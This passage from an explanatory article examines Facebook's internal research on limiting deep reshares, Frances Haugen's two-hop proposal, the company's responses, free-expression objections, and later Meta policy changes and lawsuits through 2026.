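| Removing downstream MSI | Applied it to civic and health posts from spring 2020 and made changes in a few countries | Possible loss of MSI |
| Demoting deep reshares | Applied it in at least six countries | None on record, though staff had warned of a conflict with MSI |
| Demoting Pages that repost viral content | Gave the work lower priority after April 2020 | Other projects had a "clearer integrity impact" |
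| Removing the share button | Did not adopt it | Expected harm to the business |

### The April 2020 meeting

After the change for civic and health posts, the integrity team wanted to extend it to everything else. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, presented this and several other proposals to Zuckerberg. In an April 2020 memo to colleagues, quoted by Hagey and Horwitz, she wrote that "Mark doesn't think we could go broad" with the change. He was open to testing it, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

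Stepanov did not say how large a loss would be "material." Read strictly, the condition would have been hard to meet, because MSI counted the comments and reshares that downstream MSI encouraged.

Zuckerberg refused a general launch on certain terms, but he did not stop the research. Testing remained possible, and staff later included the wider change in their plan for the Big Levers experiment.

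Zuckerberg's response on manufactured virality seems to come from the same meeting. According to TIME, the presentation was called "Big ideas to reduce prevalence of bad content" and covered measures already in use, running experiments and early concepts. The plan to demote Pages that reposted viral material was an early concept. After hearing Zuckerberg's feedback, staff wrote that they were "deprioritizing" it. He approved several other ideas, including "personalized demotions", which would lower posts in a user's feed based on that user's own feedback.

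Facebook spokesman Andy Stone denied that anyone had discouraged the research and said that staff "were free to continue to explore it". Both accounts could be true, since a team may be free to study something that its chief executive has shown little interest in. Preferring projects with clearer benefits was defensible, because staff had admitted that they did not yet know how much harm the plan would prevent, but giving the work a lower priority also made it less likely that anyone would find out.

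### Temporary use in at-risk countries

Facebook demoted deep reshares in at least six countries, including Sri Lanka, Ethiopia and Myanmar. It planned to reverse the demotion in Myanmar after the election there.

One reason to use such a measure there was the lack of alternatives. Platformer's *The tier list* reports that Facebook had no software for detecting misinformation in Myanmar, Pakistan or Ethiopia. Rolling back the demotion after the election made sense if the election was the only source of danger, but less sense if the demotion was compensating for software that would still be missing.

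Haugen told the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on the draft Online Safety Bill that Facebook used its emergency settings, known as "break-glass" measures, only once a crisis had begun. She criticised this approach and wanted the company to slow the platform down earlier, as tension rose.

### The share button and political content

Jeff Horwitz said on The Wall Street Journal's podcast, in a passage that the Center for Humane Technology quotes, that the data scientist's proposal to remove the share button was "dead on arrival" because it would clearly hurt the business. His account is second-hand, and it concerns removing the button altogether. An executive could reject that and still accept a limit on reshare chains at depth two.

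In August 2021 Facebook moved partway towards the change that Zuckerberg had declined to apply generally, announcing that it was "gradually expanding some tests to put less emphasis on" how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, the vice-president in charge of News Feed ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

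The wording suggests that, for political posts only, Facebook was also reducing the weight of the viewer's own likely response, which would go further than removing downstream MSI.

### Haugen's case for a two-hop limit

On 25 October 2021, Haugen told the Joint Committee that Facebook could grey out the share button after two reshares. She said this "has the same impact as the entire third party fact-checking system" and would work in the global south because it needs no separate system for each language. She proposed it in response to people who accused her of wanting more censorship.

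Haugen cited no document for the comparison with fact-checking, and the known internal figures do not establish it. The comparison requires knowing how much misinformation a cap would prevent and how much fact-checking prevents. The April 2019 memo has a forecast for demotion, which is a different measure from a cap, and no figure for fact-checking. The closest statement in the Big Levers note is that content-neutral measures could fill many of the gaps in fact-checking, which makes them a supplement to it. She may have had another document in mind.

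Whether a cap on reshares would match fact-checking would also depend on the country. A cap would have had to prevent a good deal of misinformation to match the fact-checkers in the United States, but any benefit would be enough in a country with no fact-checkers. "The same impact" could therefore be a modest claim in the places where Haugen thought a limit was most needed.

Haugen's point about language is stronger, because a depth counter works the same way in Amharic as in English. The results would still vary, since people in some countries depend more on reshares. She said reshares made up 35% of the News Feed in some countries, and a limit there could affect much more of what people read, whether true or false.

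### Would a limit have cost Facebook time and money?

When Baroness Kidron, a member of the committee, asked why Facebook did not do this, Haugen replied that the company did not want "1% shorter sessions", because that would also mean 1% less revenue. Facebook's revenue in 2020 was $86 billion, nearly all from advertising, so 1% shorter sessions would mean losing about $860 million a year if revenue fell in line with time spent.

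In the 2019 experiment, by contrast, staff found that restricting reshares beyond two steps had no effect on the number of sessions or on time spent. With the same number of sessions, a 1% drop in their average length would have cut total time by 1%, though the test may have been too small to detect such a change. Or Haugen may have meant broader limits, since she was talking about cracking down on reshares or adding friction to them in general. Removing every reshare in the 2020 election experiment cut time on Facebook by about 5%, so a 1% loss from a milder but still broad restriction is believable.

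Staff recorded MSI as the obstacle, both in 2019 and in Stepanov's memo. The documents support Haugen's broader charge that Facebook weighed safety against engagement, but they do not show that it rejected a two-hop cap because of shorter sessions.

### What Haugen told other authorities

Haugen's statements to American authorities were more general. In her opening statement to the Senate, quoted in *Facebook Whistleblower Files Disclosures with SEC* (Hendrix, 2021), she accused Facebook's leaders of knowing how to make its products safer and refusing to do so for the sake of profit. Her complaints to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged "material misrepresentations and omissions" in what the company told investors. According to Kissane, in *Meta in Myanmar, Part III*, she filed eight complaints, each made up of a letter and a large stack of internal documents. The research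 on reshares matters to such complaints mainly as evidence of what Facebook knew, and the SEC would not need to decide whether a two-hop limit would have worked.

In December 2021, Haugen also told staff of the House committee investigating the attack on the US Capitol that she expected Facebook to keep leading people towards extreme content for as long as MSI and downstream MSI were central to its ranking (House January 6th Committee, *Continued Interview of Frances Haugen*, 2021). She was discussing a study in which Facebook researchers set up test accounts without friends and followed the groups and pages that the site suggested. These accounts received no reshares from friends, so the study is better evidence about recommendations than about reshare chains.

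When Kidron asked whether the bill could make measures like a two-hop limit mandatory, Haugen called for compulsory risk assessments and a duty on Facebook to set out its own solutions, but did not ask the British Parliament to write the limit into law.

### The #OneClickSafer campaign

The Center for Humane Technology campaigned for the two-hop limit under the name #OneClickSafer. On its campaign page, it wrote that Facebook's integrity researchers had found the limit "more effective than the billions of dollars spent" on finding and removing harmful content.

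The campaign called the limit better than Facebook's whole effort to find and remove harmful content, which goes well beyond what Haugen said. She called it equal to fact-checking, which is only one part of Facebook's safety work. No known document contains a finding like the campaign's, and the internal tests mostly concerned demotion, not a cap on the share button.

The Center also quoted the Journal's podcast as saying that a post reshared 20 times in a row was at least ten times as likely to contain nudity, violence, hate speech or misinformation as one that nobody had reshared. The 2019 study gave a similar ratio, five to ten times, but for misinformation alone and after only a few more shares. The podcast may have drawn on different research. A figure for posts at depth 20 is little help in deciding whether to limit chains to two, five or ten reshares.

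The open letter was more careful about the drawbacks, acknowledging that some entertaining and informative posts would not spread as far or as fast and that Facebook would lose money.

### The company's replies

Backstrom's general defence was that any ranking system risks promoting some objectionable content. "Like any optimization, there's going to be some ways that it gets exploited," he told Hagey and Horwitz, and Facebook had an integrity team to find those ways and reduce the harm. The dispute was about what Facebook did after the team found such a problem.

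In response to the claim that Facebook had made society more divided, Stone said a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions", because research showed that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. The election experiment's null result on polarisation gives him some support, though reducing polarisation was not the main aim of the staff's proposals.

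Stone also told TIME that the leaked papers were "working documents from years ago" and did not reflect what the company had done since. He pointed to its newly published Content Distribution Guidelines, which describe the kinds of posts that Facebook demotes. Aaron Simpson, another spokesman, defended the purpose of sharing and said that Facebook had adjusted the weight of reshare signals for some topics. Facebook had done this for civic and health posts, but his statement does not explain why it went no further. The company did not answer reporters' more detailed questions about the reshare research.

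Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that a senior Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury in August 2026 that the company should keep its user research private, because a famous leak had shown that people would misinterpret and misrepresent it. The #OneClickSafer campaign shows that this concern has some basis. But Meta could settle much of the argument over reshares by publishing the results of the 2019 experiment and, if it ran the Big Levers test, those results too.

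### Would a limit restrict free expression?

Alec Muffett, a security engineer who had worked at Facebook for more than three years, objected to the whole approach. Rachel Axon of USA TODAY asked him about the reshare proposals in November 2021, and he later published their exchange. Muffett called viral speech the online form of "freedom of assembly" and complained that people were counting its harms and ignoring its benefits.

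One of his examples was the surge of activity on Facebook in 2015, when Turkey shot down a Russian jet. Neither Turks nor Russians much trusted their local or state news, he wrote, so a platform that stopped them from sharing messages quickly would in effect support their governments. Muffett had left Facebook over a proposal to let Chinese state agencies push down viral posts and to report the people who wrote them to the authorities.

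His example is a serious problem for the reshare speed limit. Axon described a version that would slow reshares at depth two or more if they were travelling faster than 85% of similar content. Because this threshold is relative, it would always apply to roughly the fastest 15%, even during a disaster, when the fastest posts might include urgent and accurate warnings.

The objection is weaker against a two-hop cap. Dan can still copy the post, and the cap applies regardless of his opinions. It also doesn't let an official choose which posts to suppress, as the Chinese proposal would have done. But Facebook would still decide when and where to turn the cap on, and a government might pressure it to do so during protests.

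Muffett also thought it unremarkable that reshares carried misinformation, since resharing was a main form of modern communication. That would explain why reshares carried a lot of misinformation, but not why Facebook's researchers found a higher rate of it in deep reshares than in other posts on the platform.

A limit on reshare depth can treat all opinions alike and still affect some speakers more than others. Ordinary users depend more on long reshare chains than Pages do, so the limit would reduce an eyewitness's reach more than an established publisher's. That is a drawback for a measure meant to protect speech, even though users also started most of the large misinformation trees.

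The political effect is harder to predict, because it would depend on which side relied more on long chains. Neutral wording would probably not prevent accusations of bias. Republican leaders complained to Facebook's executives about the MSI overhaul in June 2018, although MSI had no political criterion. Brad Parscale, who had run Donald Trump's digital campaign in 2016, told the Journal that "healthy" was cover for reducing the spread of conservative and Trump videos. His evidence was weak, because he said the decline in political videos began as early as mid-2017, before the overhaul. Facebook's staff may still have been right that content-neutral measures were easier to defend than judgements about individual posts.

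### Meta's policy since 2021

After 2021 Facebook reduced the visibility of political content and news much more broadly. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) examined more than five million posts by 40 American news organisations. User reactions to these posts fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to 21 pages outside news, such as those of Walmart and the NFL, rose by about 78%. The news organisations had not posted less, and the researchers found no general fall in news consumption that could explain the decline.

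Low-quality news sources lost the most visibility, but reliable ones also lost heavily. Facebook had declined to apply a content-neutral change generally, and it then adopted a topic-based policy that also reduced the reach of accurate news. The aims differed, because the later policy was partly a response to users who said they wanted less politics. The study used reactions to publishers' posts as a stand-in for visibility, so it cannot show what happened to rumours passed between users.

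Meta ended the policy in January 2025. Reactions to news then rose, especially for low-quality sources, although Talaga and colleagues had data only until 13 February. In 2025 Meta also replaced third-party fact-checking in the United States with notes written by users. Its chief product officer told a New Mexico jury in September 2026 that the switch had helped against misinformation, according to Law360's *Facebook's Notes System Better Handles Misinfo, Exec Says*. He was testifying in a case against his own company, so his word alone is limited evidence.

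Outside the United States, Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* points to a sharp fall in the moderation Facebook does on its own initiative. Facebook's transparency data show that the fall followed Zuckerberg's announcement of a "more speech, fewer mistakes" approach. A depth limit needs neither fact-checkers nor moderators, so these changes strengthen the practical case for one. But none of the announced changes concerned reshare depth, and it is unclear whether Facebook still demotes deep reshares in any country in 2026.

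### The dispute in court

The New Mexico trial ended on 25 September 2026. Jurors found that 26 of 29 public statements by Facebook and its executives were wilfully deceptive. *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the statements concerned the Cambridge Analytica data scandal and the company's policies on hate speech, violence and misinformation. However, *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections* (Schuettler, 2026) reports that the state failed to prove that Facebook had made false claims about removing harmful content. Both accounts can be true if those claims were among the three statements that jurors did not find deceptive. Neither article mentions evidence about reshares.

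Meta rejected the verdict and said it had a First Amendment right to manage its platforms as it thought best for its community. That argument would apply equally whether Meta chose to limit reshares or not.

An investors' lawsuit in California is closer to the subject because it draws on Haugen's disclosures. In the Ohio Public Employees Retirement System's *Lead Plaintiffs' Consolidated Amended Class Action Complaint* (2022), two pension funds allege that internal research showed the News Feed algorithm spreading toxic content, and that Meta and Zuckerberg chose not to fix it. According to Mondaq's *Northern District of California Pares Claims in Putative Class Action*, a judge in September 2024 dismissed the claims about some of the company's statements but found that the investors had adequately alleged that others were false or misleading. At that stage a court does not decide whether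 the allegations are true. Meta moved to dismiss an amended complaint on 30 March 2026, and Kessler Topaz's *Meta Platforms, Inc. Securities Fraud Class Action* lists the case as ongoing.
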